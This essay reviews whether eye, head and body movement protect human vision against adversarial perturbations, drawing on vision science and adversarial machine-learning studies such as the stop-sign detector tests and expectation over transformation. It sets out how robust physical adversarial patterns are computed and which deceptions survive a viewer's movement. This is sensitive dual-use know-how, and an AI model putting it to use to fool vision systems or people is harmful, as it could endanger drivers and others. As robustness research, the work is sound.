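# Eye movements, head motion and changing viewpoint as obstacles to attacking human vision

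## How people sample a scene, and what an attack on their vision would have to do

In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to cause a wrong judgement. Small changes to the pixels of a photograph can make an image-recognition program name the wrong object. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a school bus labelled as an ostrich. It is less clear how far anyone could do the same to a person. The program usually receives one fixed image, whereas a person's eyes jump several times a second, the head moves, the two eyes have slightly different views, and the light changes. A deceptive change to the world has to keep working through all of this. Moving the eyes, head or body to choose and change what the sensors receive is called active sensing.

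### Eye movements

A saccade is a fast jump of the eyes from one point to another. People typically make two to four saccades per second, which take up about 10% of viewing time, according to Laborde, Roques and colleagues (2025) in *Vision toolkit part 1. Neurophysiological foundations and experimental paradigms in eye-tracking research*. The speed of a saccade grows with its length and levels off near 600° per second. The rate of saccades depends on the task. *Zapping 500 faces in less than 100 seconds* gives rates of one to three per second in self-paced natural viewing and two to five when people look over a single scene.

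People take in most detail during fixations, the pauses between saccades. For people looking at web pages, *Similarities and Differences Between Eye and Mouse Dynamics During Web Pages Exploration* gives a mean fixation of 236 milliseconds and a mean saccade of 6.1°. Saccades were longer when people were searching for something (7.4°) than when they were browsing freely (5.1°). For scale, a thumbnail at arm's length covers very roughly 2°.

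People who look from one eye to the other in a mirror never see their eyes move, because vision is suppressed during the jump. Binda and Morrone (2022), in *Vision*, describe this suppression as partial and selective. It reduces sensitivity to motion and coarse pattern but not to fine detail or colour.

The eyes keep moving even during a fixation. They drift slowly along an erratic path, at less than 0.5° per second, and shift the image on the retina by about 0.13°, according to Laborde and colleagues. Other estimates of the speed are higher, up to about 1° per second in *Neuronal control of fixation and fixational eye movements*. A shift of 0.13° is about 8 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), several times the width of the finest detail that the sharpest part of human vision can resolve, which is about 1 arcminute.

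If anything, the evidence suggests that this jitter helps people see fine detail rather than blurring it. Laborde and colleagues explain that drift turns a static pattern into flickering light on each receptor, which strengthens the signal from fine detail and edges. Drift probably also keeps the image from fading. Both effects would presumably also strengthen the signal from a fine pattern that an attacker has added.

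Researchers disagree more about microsaccades, the very small saccades that occur once or twice a second when people try to hold their gaze. Early studies counted only movements up to about 0.25°, and recent ones go as high as 1° or 2°. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) use a range of 2 to 100 arcminutes and hypothesise that these movements make human vision more robust, as well as refreshing the receptors. But most data on microsaccades come from laboratories where a chin rest holds the head. Laborde and colleagues cite one recording of a naturalistic task in which only 2 of 3,375 saccades qualified as microsaccades. If they are that rare in daily life, ordinary saccades and drift are better candidates for any protective effect.

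### The fovea and the periphery

Saccades matter because sharp vision covers so little of the scene. The fovea is the central part of the retina with the sharpest vision, and definitions of its size vary. Strasburger (2020), in *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision*, gives about 5° across as the standard figure, but warns that vision scientists often use "foveal" to mean only the central 1.4° or 0.5°. *Analysis of Eye and Head Tracking Movements During a Puck-Hitting Task* uses a foveal area of 2° and calls the boundary nominal. Elsayed and colleagues use 5°. By any of these figures, the fovea covers a tiny part of the visual field, which extends about 107° to each side.

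Acuity falls linearly with eccentricity, the angular distance from the point a person is looking at, and the fall is gentler than textbook pictures suggest. By Strasburger's estimates, the smallest gap a person can resolve grows by about 0.5 to 1 arcminute for every degree of eccentricity. If the smallest visible gap is 1 arcminute at the centre, it would therefore be about 6 to 11 arcminutes 10° away.

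Crowding is a tighter limit. People fail to recognise an object in the periphery when other objects are too close to it. The clear space they need is about half the object's distance from the centre of gaze, so an object 10° away needs about 5°. This spacing increases with eccentricity about 30 times as fast as the smallest gap people can resolve. *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision* (Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz, 2020) accordingly describes peripheral vision as closer to the perception of texture than to a blurred photograph. People perceive the overall statistics of a region but lose the shape and position of individual things in it.

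Elsayed and colleagues point out that a perturbation (the change an attacker adds) has no effect on a person if it lies in their peripheral vision and takes high acuity to see. A fine-grained perturbation can therefore work only where the person is looking, which changes two to four times a second. A coarse perturbation works over a much wider area, but people are also more likely to notice it.

People also combine what they see in successive fixations. Stewart and colleagues review experiments in which observers averaged the peripheral view of an object before a saccade with the foveal view after it, which reduced their uncertainty. Averaging helps against errors that differ from glance to glance, but not against an error that every glance shares, which is the kind an attacker would want to produce.

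### Head movement, two eyes and depth

The head is almost always in motion. Laborde and colleagues note that reading would be impossible without reflexes that turn the eyes against the movement of the head. People also move their heads to shift their gaze. Horizontal shifts of more than about 40° require a head movement, and for smaller ones some people turn their heads nearly every time while others hardly do.

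In most laboratory studies of visual search, participants sit in front of a screen and don't move around. Wu and Tsotsos (2025), in *Real-world visual search goes beyond eye movements*, let people walk freely through a space of 3 by 4 metres while they looked for toys on tables and in partly covered cages. The participants used their full range of eye and head motion. They raised and lowered their heads to suit the objects' positions and found unobstructed lines of sight into the cages. Their searches were highly accurate, even though they had no training in the space. An attacker who prepares an object for one viewpoint therefore can't rely on people staying at that viewpoint.

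Reflexive eye movements can compensate for head rotation, but they can compensate for sideways head movement at only one distance at a time. The images of near and far points therefore move relative to each other on the retina, which is called motion parallax. Binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' images, follows the same geometry. Li, He and colleagues (2025) show in *Depth Perception Based on the Interaction of Binocular Disparity and Motion Parallax* that moving one eye sideways by the distance between the eyes produces the same image shift as looking with both eyes at once. They also cite evidence that head movements of a few millimetres can affect perceived depth.

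The size of the effect is easy to work out. For two points at distances *d* and *d* + Δ*d*, and eyes a distance *I* apart, the disparity in radians is approximately

*I* × Δ*d* / *d*²

as long as Δ*d* is small compared with *d*. The distance between the pupils is 50 to 75 millimetres in most adults, according to *Cue combination for depth perception in macular degeneration*. The clinically accepted threshold for disparity is 40 arcseconds, or two thirds of an arcminute. With eyes 65 millimetres apart, a person at that threshold can detect a depth difference of about 3 millimetres at a distance of 1 metre, but only of about 30 centimetres at 10 metres. Disparity is a strong check on a false appearance of depth at arm's length and a weak one across a street.

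Both cues carry information about shape and distance, so they can reveal that a picture of a hole is flat, but they do not expose a misleading colour or pattern on a real surface, because it moves with the surface. People also do not always use the depth information available to them. In *Comparison of Depth-Related Visuomotor Task Performance in Uniocular Individuals*, people with one eye covered performed a buzz-wire task, which requires judging depth accurately. Their head movements produced shifts of about 4 arcminutes, well above the published threshold of 1 to 1.3 arcminutes for motion parallax, but the participants did no better than when the experimenters restricted their head movement.

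### Changing light

Human vision works over a range of about 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in light level. Domdei, Sauer and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing visual performance during intense luminance changes in virtual reality*, put the range within a typical natural scene at about two orders, and the change on walking indoors from bright sun at up to three. *Abrupt darkening under high dynamic range (HDR) luminance invokes facilitation* mentions far more extreme scenes, with contrasts of 100,000 to 1, and notes that large changes in brightness typically come from moving the gaze between bright and dark parts of a static scene.

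The pupil responds within hundreds of milliseconds but compensates for only a small part of such a change. The light receptors also adapt, and do so locally, as Chen, Ingram and colleagues (2024) stress in *Predictably manipulating photoreceptor light responses*. Estimates of how long this takes differ widely. Domdei and colleagues give about 30 seconds for the cones, the daylight receptors, to shift their working range by a factor of ten. Reeves, Grayhem and Hwang (2018), in *Rapid Adaptation of Night Vision*, found that most adaptation takes less than 0.6 seconds. The longer figure may describe the slow remainder. The same painted pattern can therefore produce quite different signals in the eye from one moment to the next, and an attacker who depends on faint contrasts has to allow for that.

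### How an attacker finds a perturbation

Against a neural network the procedure is mechanical. A network that classifies images takes in pixel values *X* and gives a probability *P*(*y* | *X*) for each label *y*. Suppose an attacker wants it to label a cat as a dog. The attacker looks for an altered image *X*′ that makes

−log *P*(dog | *X*′)

as small as possible, which is the same as making the probability of "dog" as large as possible. The attacker computes the gradient of this quantity: one number per pixel, which gives the direction and rate of change if that pixel becomes slightly brighter. The next step is to nudge every pixel in the direction that helps, trim any change that exceeds a set limit, and compute the gradient again. After a number of rounds the network answers "dog". Each nudge is tiny, but thousands of them push the same way.

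This is a targeted attack, because the attacker has chosen the wrong answer in advance. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong answer and simply lowers the probability of the correct label.

The limit on the change is called the perturbation budget, and it is commonly measured in two ways. An L-infinity budget caps the change to each pixel separately. Fort and Lakshminarayanan use the standard value of 8/255, which allows every pixel to change by about 3% of the range from black to white. Elsayed and colleagues allowed 32/255, or about 12.5%, which people could see on the screen. An L2 budget caps the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The two budgets can permit very different changes. In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, changing every pixel by 8/255 has an L2 size of about 3.1. Turning ten pixels from black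 to white has nearly the same L2 size but far exceeds the L-infinity budget.

Nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, so an attack on people has to be a transfer attack, computed on a model and then tried on a different target. Transfer between models is common. Elsayed and colleagues cite work showing that an image that fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth that the attacker never examined. Experiments are needed to show whether attacks also transfer to people.

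All of this assumes that the attacker writes pixel values straight into the model. In a physical attack, the attacker alters an object or scene, and a camera or an eye then views it from a distance, at an angle and in a light that the attacker does not fully control. Some perturbations can't survive this. The best-known adversarial image, a panda that a network takes for a gibbon, depends on changes smaller than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image file, so saving the picture in that format would destroy them. But Elsayed and colleagues report earlier work in which photographs of adversarial images in the physical world still fooled a network. Pixel budgets also lose much of their meaning in a physical attack. Someone painting an object is limited by the area they can cover, the colours they can mix and the chance that somebody notices.

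### A mistake, visible or not

Many authors describe adversarial perturbations as invisible. Fort and Lakshminarayanan, for instance, call them "typically human-imperceptible". This is accurate for most attacks on networks, but Elsayed and colleagues argue that it is a bad definition. They follow an earlier one, which defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. This definition requires neither invisibility nor disagreement with human judgement.

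An adversarial example for people has to be defined using a standard of correctness apart from what the deceived person says. If it were defined as an input that produces an answer different from the human one, the definition would contradict itself. The perturbation cannot be required to be invisible either, because changing what someone takes an object to be changes what they perceive. The right answer is easy to establish for some tasks, such as Elsayed and colleagues' example of judging whether a number is prime. It is harder for pictures, since an altered photograph may no longer be a photograph of anything. Elsayed and colleagues use the label that people give the unaltered image and assume that a small perturbation does not change the right answer.

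That assumption gets weaker as the perturbation grows. Someone who repaints a picture of a cat until it is a picture of a dog has not fooled the viewer who says "dog". It is easier to tell whether a viewer is wrong about a physical object, because there is usually a fact to check, such as whether the floor has a step in it.

### Three kinds of attacker

How much a viewer's movements matter depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who paints an object or puts a sticker on it makes one change and then has no further influence. In ten seconds a viewer may fixate on that object 20 to 40 times, from several positions and under shifting light, and the same change has to work every time.

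Someone who controls an ordinary screen has more power. They decide exactly what light leaves each point and can change it many times a second, and they can often guess how far away the viewer sits. They do not know where the viewer is looking, so they can't tell which part of the picture is falling on the fovea. (Laboratory experiments get round this by asking people to look at a mark and then flashing a picture for less than the length of a normal fixation.)

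An attacker who controls a display that tracks the viewer has that information too. With a gaze-contingent display, a screen or headset that changes its picture according to where the viewer is looking, an attacker could in principle prepare a new image for every glance. This attacker could then use the movements that hinder the other two attackers to choose what to show next.

There are three main views on how much this movement protects people. The first is that active sensing is a real defence, because each new glance changes the image enough to break a perturbation that worked on the previous one. The second is that movement only makes an attack harder, since an attacker can optimise a single perturbation to work on average over many viewpoints, scales and lighting conditions, a method called expectation over transformation. The third is that human robustness comes mainly from how the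 brain interprets visual input, so people would keep most of it even if they could not move at all.

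## The view that active sensing is a real defence

Some researchers who build vision systems think eye movements explain much of why people are more robust to adversarial attacks than machines. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human Eyes Inspired Recurrent Neural Networks are More Robust Against Adversarial Noises*, attribute human robustness to the way the eyes sample a scene and the brain processes those samples. Liu, Tso and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Vision Robustness to Adversarial Attacks through Foveal-Peripheral and Saccadic Mechanisms*, hypothesise that the brain fills in the predictable parts of a scene from past experience and samples the rest closely. On their account, changing the visual input alone is unlikely to affect a person without the person noticing. Both groups tested their ideas on networks with simulated fixations.

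The case for a real defence can be set out in five steps:

1. An attacker tunes a perturbation to one sampling of the image, at a particular position, distance and angle and in a particular light.
2. Every movement of the eyes, head or body produces a new sampling, in which the perturbation is shifted, rescaled, blurred or differently lit.
3. People still recognise real objects after such changes, because they have seen objects at many sizes and positions. They have no such experience of the perturbation.
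4. The attacker does not control the viewer's movements and so cannot tune the perturbation to the next sampling.
5. The effect of the perturbation therefore averages out over several glances, unless the attacker makes the change so large that the viewer notices it.

### Why a new sampling can break a perturbation

The argument depends heavily on its claim that movement disrupts the perturbation more than it disrupts recognition. If a new view weakened both equally, moving would not help the viewer. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) proposed this difference and tested it on three image-recognition networks. The paper uses "foveation" to mean selecting one region of an image, resizing it to the network's usual input size and discarding the rest. This imitates a change of gaze but leaves out the blurred periphery of a real eye.

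Their explanation starts from the observation that a network responds almost linearly to small changes in an object it recognises. Its score for the correct label is then approximately

*w* · *x* + *w* · *ε*

where *x* is the original image, *ε* is the perturbation and *w* is a list of weights, one for each pixel. The attacker chooses *ε* to make the second term strongly negative. After a crop *T*, the score becomes

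*w* · *T*(*x*) + *w* · *T*(*ε*)

Training on objects in many positions and sizes keeps the first term high. Nothing in the training keeps the second term strongly negative.

A simplified example shows how much of an attack's effect a new sampling of the image could remove. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with weights of equal size, and the attacker changes each pixel by one unit in the harmful direction. The total effect is 10,000 units. If the new sampling completely scrambled the match between the changes and the weights, the total would typically be about 100 units, in either direction. A real crop scrambles the match less thoroughly, especially if the perturbation consists of large patches, because a small shift leaves most of a large patch where it was.

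Luo and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. One of the networks, AlexNet, classified 78.4% of unaltered images correctly, but only 0.5% of perturbed ones. Cropping the perturbed images to the object raised its accuracy to 78.0%. Across all three networks, accuracy rose from about 1% or less to between 71% and 83%, depending on the crop. The perturbation had to be five to eight times as large to fool the networks again after the crop.

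The recovery looks more dramatic than it is because the attack used the smallest perturbation that would cause an error, and weakening that perturbation even slightly can restore the right answer. When Luo and colleagues instead gave every image a perturbation of the same barely visible size, cropping improved accuracy by 30% to 40%.

They also found that averaging over ten crops was only a little better than using one, so most of the protection came from disturbing the perturbation and little from combining several looks. This supports the claim that movement breaks a perturbation more than it supports the claim that the effect averages out.

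An attacker who knows about the crop can allow for it. Luo and colleagues computed perturbations for images already cropped to the object, and accuracy fell to between 2% and 3%. Using a different crop then raised it to between 75% and 84%. They point out that a defender can choose a new crop at the last moment but can't retrain a network then. A person looking at an object has a similar advantage over an attacker who has already painted it. However, Luo and colleagues designed each perturbation for only one crop, not the whole range the defender might choose.

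Luo and colleagues call human robustness a "remaining puzzle" and suggest that people may be protected because they look at salient regions and see the background at low resolution. Their results count against this as the main explanation, because a perturbation confined to the background did far less harm than one confined to the object. Blurring the background would therefore remove the less harmful part.

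The question is still open. *Foveation* (Pramod and Deza, 2026) reviews five hypotheses about why animals have a fovea. One is that people do not suffer from adversarial images because the uneven resolution of their eyes has given them a more robust way of representing what they see. Pramod and Deza say this needs more research. If it is correct, some of the protection should remain even when the eyes are still, which would also fit the view that human robustness comes from how the brain interprets what the eyes see.

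### The stop-sign experiments of 2017

The best-known evidence that physical movement defeats attacks concerns road signs. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) asked whether an altered stop sign would fool a car driving towards it. They attacked both classifier networks, which label a whole image, and detector networks, which have to find the objects in a scene before labelling them.

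They took photographs of stop signs, cropped them to the sign and computed perturbations by three methods. The fast sign method changes every pixel once, the iterative method takes many smaller steps, and L-BFGS searches for a small change that causes an error. They allowed unusually large perturbations to give the attacks a good chance. For the fast sign method, each pixel could change by 20% of the range from black to white. They then printed the images on A4 paper, photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran YOLO, a standard detector, on the photographs.

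The table gives the detection rate for perturbed signs as a percentage of the rate for clean signs at the same distance. A low percentage means the attack worked.

| Attack | Network used to compute it | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sign | Detector | 88% | 104% |
| Iterative | Detector | 45% | 96% |
| L-BFGS | Detector | 52% | 118% |
| Fast sign | Classifier | 70% | 23% |
| Iterative | Classifier | 60% | 67% |
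| L-BFGS | Classifier | 100% | 113% |

The clearest evidence for the defence comes from the iterative attack on the detector. Up close, the detector found fewer than half as many perturbed signs as clean ones, but from three times as far away it found nearly as many.

But the detector found almost as many of the perturbed signs at 1.5 metres (27%) as at 0.5 metres (29%), while its detection rate for clean signs fell from 65% to 28%. If the attack had kept its strength, the detector should have found only about 13% of the perturbed signs at the greater distance. This suggests that the attack weakened, but at that distance the detector missed most of the clean signs too. Figures above 100% are probably noise, since there is no obvious reason why a perturbation should make a sign easier to find.

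The fast sign attack on the classifier, by contrast, worked much better from further away. Detection fell from 70% of the clean rate at 0.5 metres to 23% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues explain that perturbations computed on the classifier were generally coarser and easier to make out from a distance. They conclude that a perturbation works best at a particular distance, which need not be the closest. A person who steps back from a suspicious object may therefore weaken one attack but strengthen another.

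They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector mistook one perturbed sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. In a smaller laboratory test, the detector mistook a perturbed sign for a toilet from about 20 centimetres away at one angle, but recognised it from other angles.

Lu and colleagues argue that a few wrong frames would not matter, because a car could take a running majority vote. This works if most frames are right and the errors are independent. If each look has a 30% chance of being wrong, a majority of 21 looks is wrong less than 3% of the time. A person making three fixations per second would need seven seconds to take 21 looks. But if each look has a 70% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong more than 97% of the time. Voting makes no difference if every look shares the same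 error.

A second study that year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), examined an apparent counterexample. Another group had used posters and stickers to make stop signs that fooled a classifier from a range of distances and angles. Lu and colleagues ran two detectors on the same pictures and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The study suggests that the original attack succeeded because the classifier received images cropped closely to the sign and resized, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle.

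They argue that to fool a detector, a pattern would have to survive changes in scale, viewing angle and light, as well as errors in where the detector places its box around the sign. They saw "no evidence" at the time that such patterns existed, though they did not claim that detectors were immune. They also found it puzzling that such patterns could exist at all. A pattern that works from every angle and distance must cause a connected family of errors across those views, and it is not obvious why a network's mistakes would be so orderly. Training on many views of real objects may also make a network's mistakes consistent across views. In that case, the tolerance to changes in viewpoint that helps a viewer recognise objects would also help an attacker.

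### How large the change has to be

By the end of the year, three of the same researchers had made such patterns. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, adjusted a single pattern to lower the detector's average score across many video frames taken from different distances and angles. Other researchers had meanwhile made an adversarial turtle that classifiers mislabelled from many angles. Patterns could therefore survive movement, and the remaining question was how large they had to be.

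In the face experiments, the detector missed the face in all 60 frames used to compute the attack with a small perturbation, but it still found the face in 16 of 20 new frames. With a large perturbation, it found the face in only 1 of the 20. The researchers added these perturbations to the video frames digitally. Printed stop signs needed even larger changes. Of three printed patterns, only the most extreme made the sign reliably hard to detect, and even then the result depended on the background and the brightness of the print.

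Lu and colleagues suggest that small perturbations work by adding up many tiny numerical effects, which a change of view easily disrupts. They think large ones make the network recognise a pattern, which it can still recognise from a different view, as it would a real object. To test this, they halved each image's resolution and then enlarged it again. The detector recovered all 10 signs with small perturbations made for a single image, but only 8 of 110 images carrying one of the patterns made for many views.

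This is the best support for the last step of the argument, that an attacker must make a change large enough to notice. *ShapeShifter* (2018), a physical attack on another stop-sign detector, likewise describes its perturbations as overt and says a person would probably notice them but probably would not be fooled. However, a person can notice a change without recognising it as an attack; a driver may notice stickers on a sign and think no more about them.

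All of these experiments used networks, and all began with a perturbation that worked from at least one view. They show that movement can break an attack on a machine. Applying the argument to people requires working out what their movements change.

### Fine detail and the fovea

Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures 15.24 centimetres wide on a screen 61 centimetres away, so each picture spanned 14.2°, or 852 arcminutes. If such a picture is 300 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 2.8 arcminutes. The fovea can resolve detail of about 1 arcminute, so a person looking straight at individual pixels can see them if the contrast is high enough.

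Away from the centre of gaze, the smallest gap a person can resolve is approximately

*S*(*E*) = *S*₀ × (1 + *E* / *E*₂)

where *E* is the eccentricity, *S*₀ is the limit at the centre and *E*₂ is the eccentricity at which the limit has doubled. With *S*₀ = 1 arcminute, values of *E*₂ from 1° to 2° give the range of about 6 to 11 arcminutes at 10° that follows from Strasburger's estimates.

Recent measurements agree fairly well with this range. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested letters with other shapes close by in *Visual acuity and stereopsis across the parafoveal and perifoveal retina*, and their results at 10° from the centre of gaze correspond to 6 to 10 arcminutes. At 10°, a person therefore cannot resolve single pixels in this picture.

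By the same formula, the limit reaches 2.8 arcminutes between 2° and 4° from the centre of gaze. A person looking at the middle of the picture can therefore resolve single pixels in only about 5% to 20% of its area. They have to take in the finest part of the pattern in pieces, whereas a network receives all 90,000 pixels at once. At viewing distances beyond about 1.75 metres, each pixel covers less than 1 arcminute, and even the fovea can't resolve it.

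The eye's limited resolution is a real obstacle to perturbations made of single pixels, but an attacker can get round it fairly easily. At the corners of the picture, 10° from its centre, the limit is 6 to 11 arcminutes, and patches two to four pixels wide are large enough to resolve. An attacker can also take the eye's limits into account from the start. Elsayed and colleagues placed a layer in front of each network that blurred the image according to the eye's resolution and the distance to the screen. As long as viewers looked at the middle of the picture, the attack therefore did not rely on detail they could not see.

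Crowding could make peripheral vision a poorer target than these figures suggest, because people stop seeing how small features are arranged well before they stop seeing the features themselves. But it might help an attacker whose pattern depends only on overall texture.

### False depth, two eyes and a moving head

Suppose someone paints a step on a flat floor, or hides a real step with paint. How well the two eyes can reveal the truth depends mostly on distance. For eyes 6.3 centimetres apart and a depth difference of 5 centimetres, the disparity at 1 metre is

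0.063 × 0.05 / 1² = 0.00315 radians

or about 11 arcminutes. At 10 metres it is a hundredth of that, about 6.5 arcseconds.

Most people can't detect a disparity that small. In *Effects of Target Size and Test Distance on Stereoacuity*, the average threshold was about 45 arcseconds at 2.5 metres, 35 at 5 metres and 25 at 7.5 metres. But *The Stereoscopic Anisotropy Develops During Childhood* reports thresholds ranging from 1.4 to 365 arcseconds in 156 people, and three others had no measurable stereo vision. The best observers could therefore detect the 5-centimetre step from 10 metres away, but someone with an average threshold would have to come within about 4 metres.

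They would also have to look near it. Yu and colleagues found that the typical threshold for disparity rose from about 2 arcminutes at 2.5° from the centre of gaze to about 13 arcminutes at 7.5°. At 10°, they could not measure stereo vision in 82% of tests. Even at 1 metre, where the step produces 11 arcminutes of disparity, a typical person looking 7.5° to one side could miss it. Eye movements therefore matter for detecting false depth as well as fine detail.

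Moving the head sideways can make up for distance. The same formula applies, with the distance the head moves in place of the distance between the eyes. Moving 63 centimetres, ten times the distance between the eyes, produces ten times the shift, or about 65 arcseconds for the 5-centimetre step in depth seen from 10 metres. That is close to the published threshold for motion parallax of 1 to 1.3 arcminutes. People may need to move further, since they do not always use the available parallax.

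### Which changes of view expose which deceptions

Changing light can expose a different set of tricks. A painted shadow, unlike a real one, stays where it is when the light source moves. Two paints can match under one lamp and look different under another, because they reflect different mixtures of wavelengths. But the viewer often has little control over the light, and may have to wait for it to change or carry the object to a window. Changing the light also does not expose paint that really is the colour it appears to be.

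| Change of view | Deception it works against | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at a different point | Perturbations that depend on fine detail across the whole picture | Has little effect on patches large enough to resolve in the periphery |
| Comparing the two eyes' views | A flat picture of a hole, step or solid object | Works to about 4 metres for a 5-centimetre depth difference and an average observer |
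| Moving the head or body sideways | The same false depth, at greater distances | Needs a larger movement as distance grows |
| Seeing the object in different light | Painted shadows and colours that match only under one light | Needs a change of light that the viewer may not control |

None of these changes exposes a coarse false texture painted on a real surface. A painted blotch 5 centimetres wide covers nearly 3° at 1 metre and 17 arcminutes at 10 metres, so a person can resolve it at both distances, even when looking 10° away from it. Because the paint is on the surface, stereo vision and head movement reveal nothing wrong. Ordinary paint also gets brighter and darker with the light, like the rest of the object.

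Each new glance therefore gives the viewer another accurate view of the same misleading pattern, as often happens with camouflage. People can also misjudge the shape of a surface. For example, they usually see a hollow mask, a face that curves inwards, as curving outwards, even when depth cues are available. The viewer sees the blotch clearly but misidentifies it, and looking from another position does not necessarily correct that.

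## The view that active sensing only raises the cost of an attack

Movement can break a perturbation that an attacker computed for one viewing position, but the attacker can also plan for movement. According to this view, changes of distance, angle and light force the attacker to use a larger or coarser pattern and to spend longer computing it, but a pattern that works from most positions usually exists.

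The main evidence for this position comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018). Their method, expectation over transformation, includes changes of viewpoint in the computation of the adversarial example.

### How expectation over transformation works

An ordinary targeted attack maximises log *P*(*y* | *x*′), where *x*′ is the altered image and *y* the wrong label. In expectation over transformation, the attacker first chooses a distribution *T* of transformations, such as rotations, shifts and changes of brightness, each with its own probability. They then maximise the average over that distribution:

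E[log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*′))], with *t* drawn from *T*

Here *t*(*x*′) is the network's input after the transformation *t*. The logarithm favours patterns that work reasonably well from every view. A pattern that gives the wrong label a probability of 50% from every view scores −0.69. One that gives it 90% from nine views in ten but 0.1% from the tenth scores −0.79, which is worse.

The limit on the size of the change also applies after the transformation. For a solid object, *x* is a texture, a flat sheet of colours that wraps around the object, and *t*(*x*) is a picture of the object from one position. Athalye and colleagues wanted to limit the difference that a viewer would see in the picture, so they measured the average distance between *t*(*x*′) and *t*(*x*), not the distance between the two textures. They used a colour scale called LAB, in which equal distances roughly match equal differences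 to the human eye. The full quantity to maximise is

E[log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*′)) − *λ* × ‖LAB(*t*(*x*′)) − LAB(*t*(*x*))‖]

where a larger *λ* puts more weight on keeping the change small.

Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so the attacker estimates it by sampling:

1. Draw a batch of random transformations. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues used 40 views at a time, at least 8 of them new in each round.
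2. Apply each transformation to the altered texture and to the original.
3. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the texture for each view.
4. Average the gradients, nudge the texture in that direction and trim any colour that falls outside the possible range.
5. Draw a new batch and repeat.

The third step needs a way to work back from the picture to the texture. Once the pose, distance and light are fixed, simple rendering is linear, and the picture is

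*t*(*x*) = *Mx* + *b*

Each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels, with the weights in *M*, plus a constant in *b* for things such as the background. Suppose one picture pixel covers four texture pixels equally, in light that halves their brightness. Each texture pixel then has a weight of 0.125. If brightening the picture pixel by one unit would raise the score by 0.8, brightening any one of the four texture pixels by one unit would raise it by 0.1. Texture pixels on the far side of the object have a weight of zero, so they get a gradient only from views that show them. Athalye and colleagues modified an existing renderer to supply *M* and *b* for every new pose.

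### Flat images, a turtle and a baseball

They tested the method on Inception v3, a standard image classifier, with wrong labels chosen at random. The transformations for flat images included rotations of up to 22.5° in either direction, rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, noise and small changes in brightness. For solid objects they used ten computer models, including a barrel, a dog and a taxi, each with 20 different wrong labels. The rendered objects could be in any orientation.

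They also 3D-printed two objects in colour, a turtle intended for the network to classify as a rifle and a baseball intended for it to classify as an espresso. Because the printer's colours were inaccurate, they added random colour errors to the set of transformations. They also added lighting changes that ranged from half to double the normal brightness. They then photographed each object 100 times while walking around it and moving it up and down.

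| Attack | Views tested | Wrong label the attacker chose | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images | 1,000 random transformations each | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 rendered objects | 100 random views each | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

The network had classified about 70% of the views correctly before the attack, and it recognised unaltered prints of the turtle and baseball every time. The attack's success rate varied widely across the rendered objects, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points and a long tail of objects on which the attack often failed.

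A new view seldom restored the right answer. When the network did not classify the turtle as a rifle, it usually labelled it as something related, such as a revolver or a holster. It often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". This fits Lu and colleagues' suggestion that networks recognise a large perturbation as a pattern.

Athalye and colleagues write that the method can fail if the allowed perturbation is too small or the chosen set of transformations is too wide. Their extreme example of the second is a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which no perturbation could survive. In less extreme cases, a wider set generally requires a larger perturbation. Surviving rotations of up to 30° takes a smaller perturbation than surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling together, and solid objects generally need larger perturbations than flat images.

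The method also guarantees nothing outside the chosen set. For the turtle and the baseball, the camera distance in the computation ranged only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a change of 20%. A person who approaches an object from 10 metres to 1 metre changes the distance tenfold. The photographs are good evidence that one pattern can survive rotation and changes of light, but weaker evidence that it can survive a viewer's approach.

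### Why movement favours coarse patterns

A simple calculation shows what an attacker has to give up. Suppose a viewer measures the evidence for a wrong label by comparing the image with a template of stripes, whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave with a frequency of *f* cycles per pixel. The attacker adds matching stripes of amplitude *A*. If the image then shifts sideways by *u* pixels, the stripes push the score by

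*A* × cos(2π*fu*)

The push is strongest with no shift, disappears after a quarter of a cycle and works against the attacker after half a cycle. If every shift in a range of *L* pixels, centred on zero, is equally likely, the average push is

*A* × sin(π*fL*) / (π*fL*)

The factor that multiplies *A* is sinc(*fL*). With a range of 10 pixels and stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, *fL* is 2.5 and the factor is about 0.127, so the attacker needs about 7.9 times the amplitude to get the same average push as against a still viewer. If the stripes repeat every 40 pixels, the factor is 0.90 and the attacker needs only about 1.1 times the amplitude.

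Suppose an attack on a still viewer needs an amplitude of 2/255 and the budget is 8/255. Against the moving viewer, the fine stripes would need almost 16/255, twice the budget, while the coarse ones would need about 2.2/255.

The average overstates how well the fine stripes work, because they push the score in the intended direction for only 60% of the shifts. Increasing their amplitude strengthens the push in both directions without changing that share. The coarse stripes always push the score in the intended direction, with at least 71% of their full strength. Movement therefore rules out many fine patterns but barely affects coarse ones.

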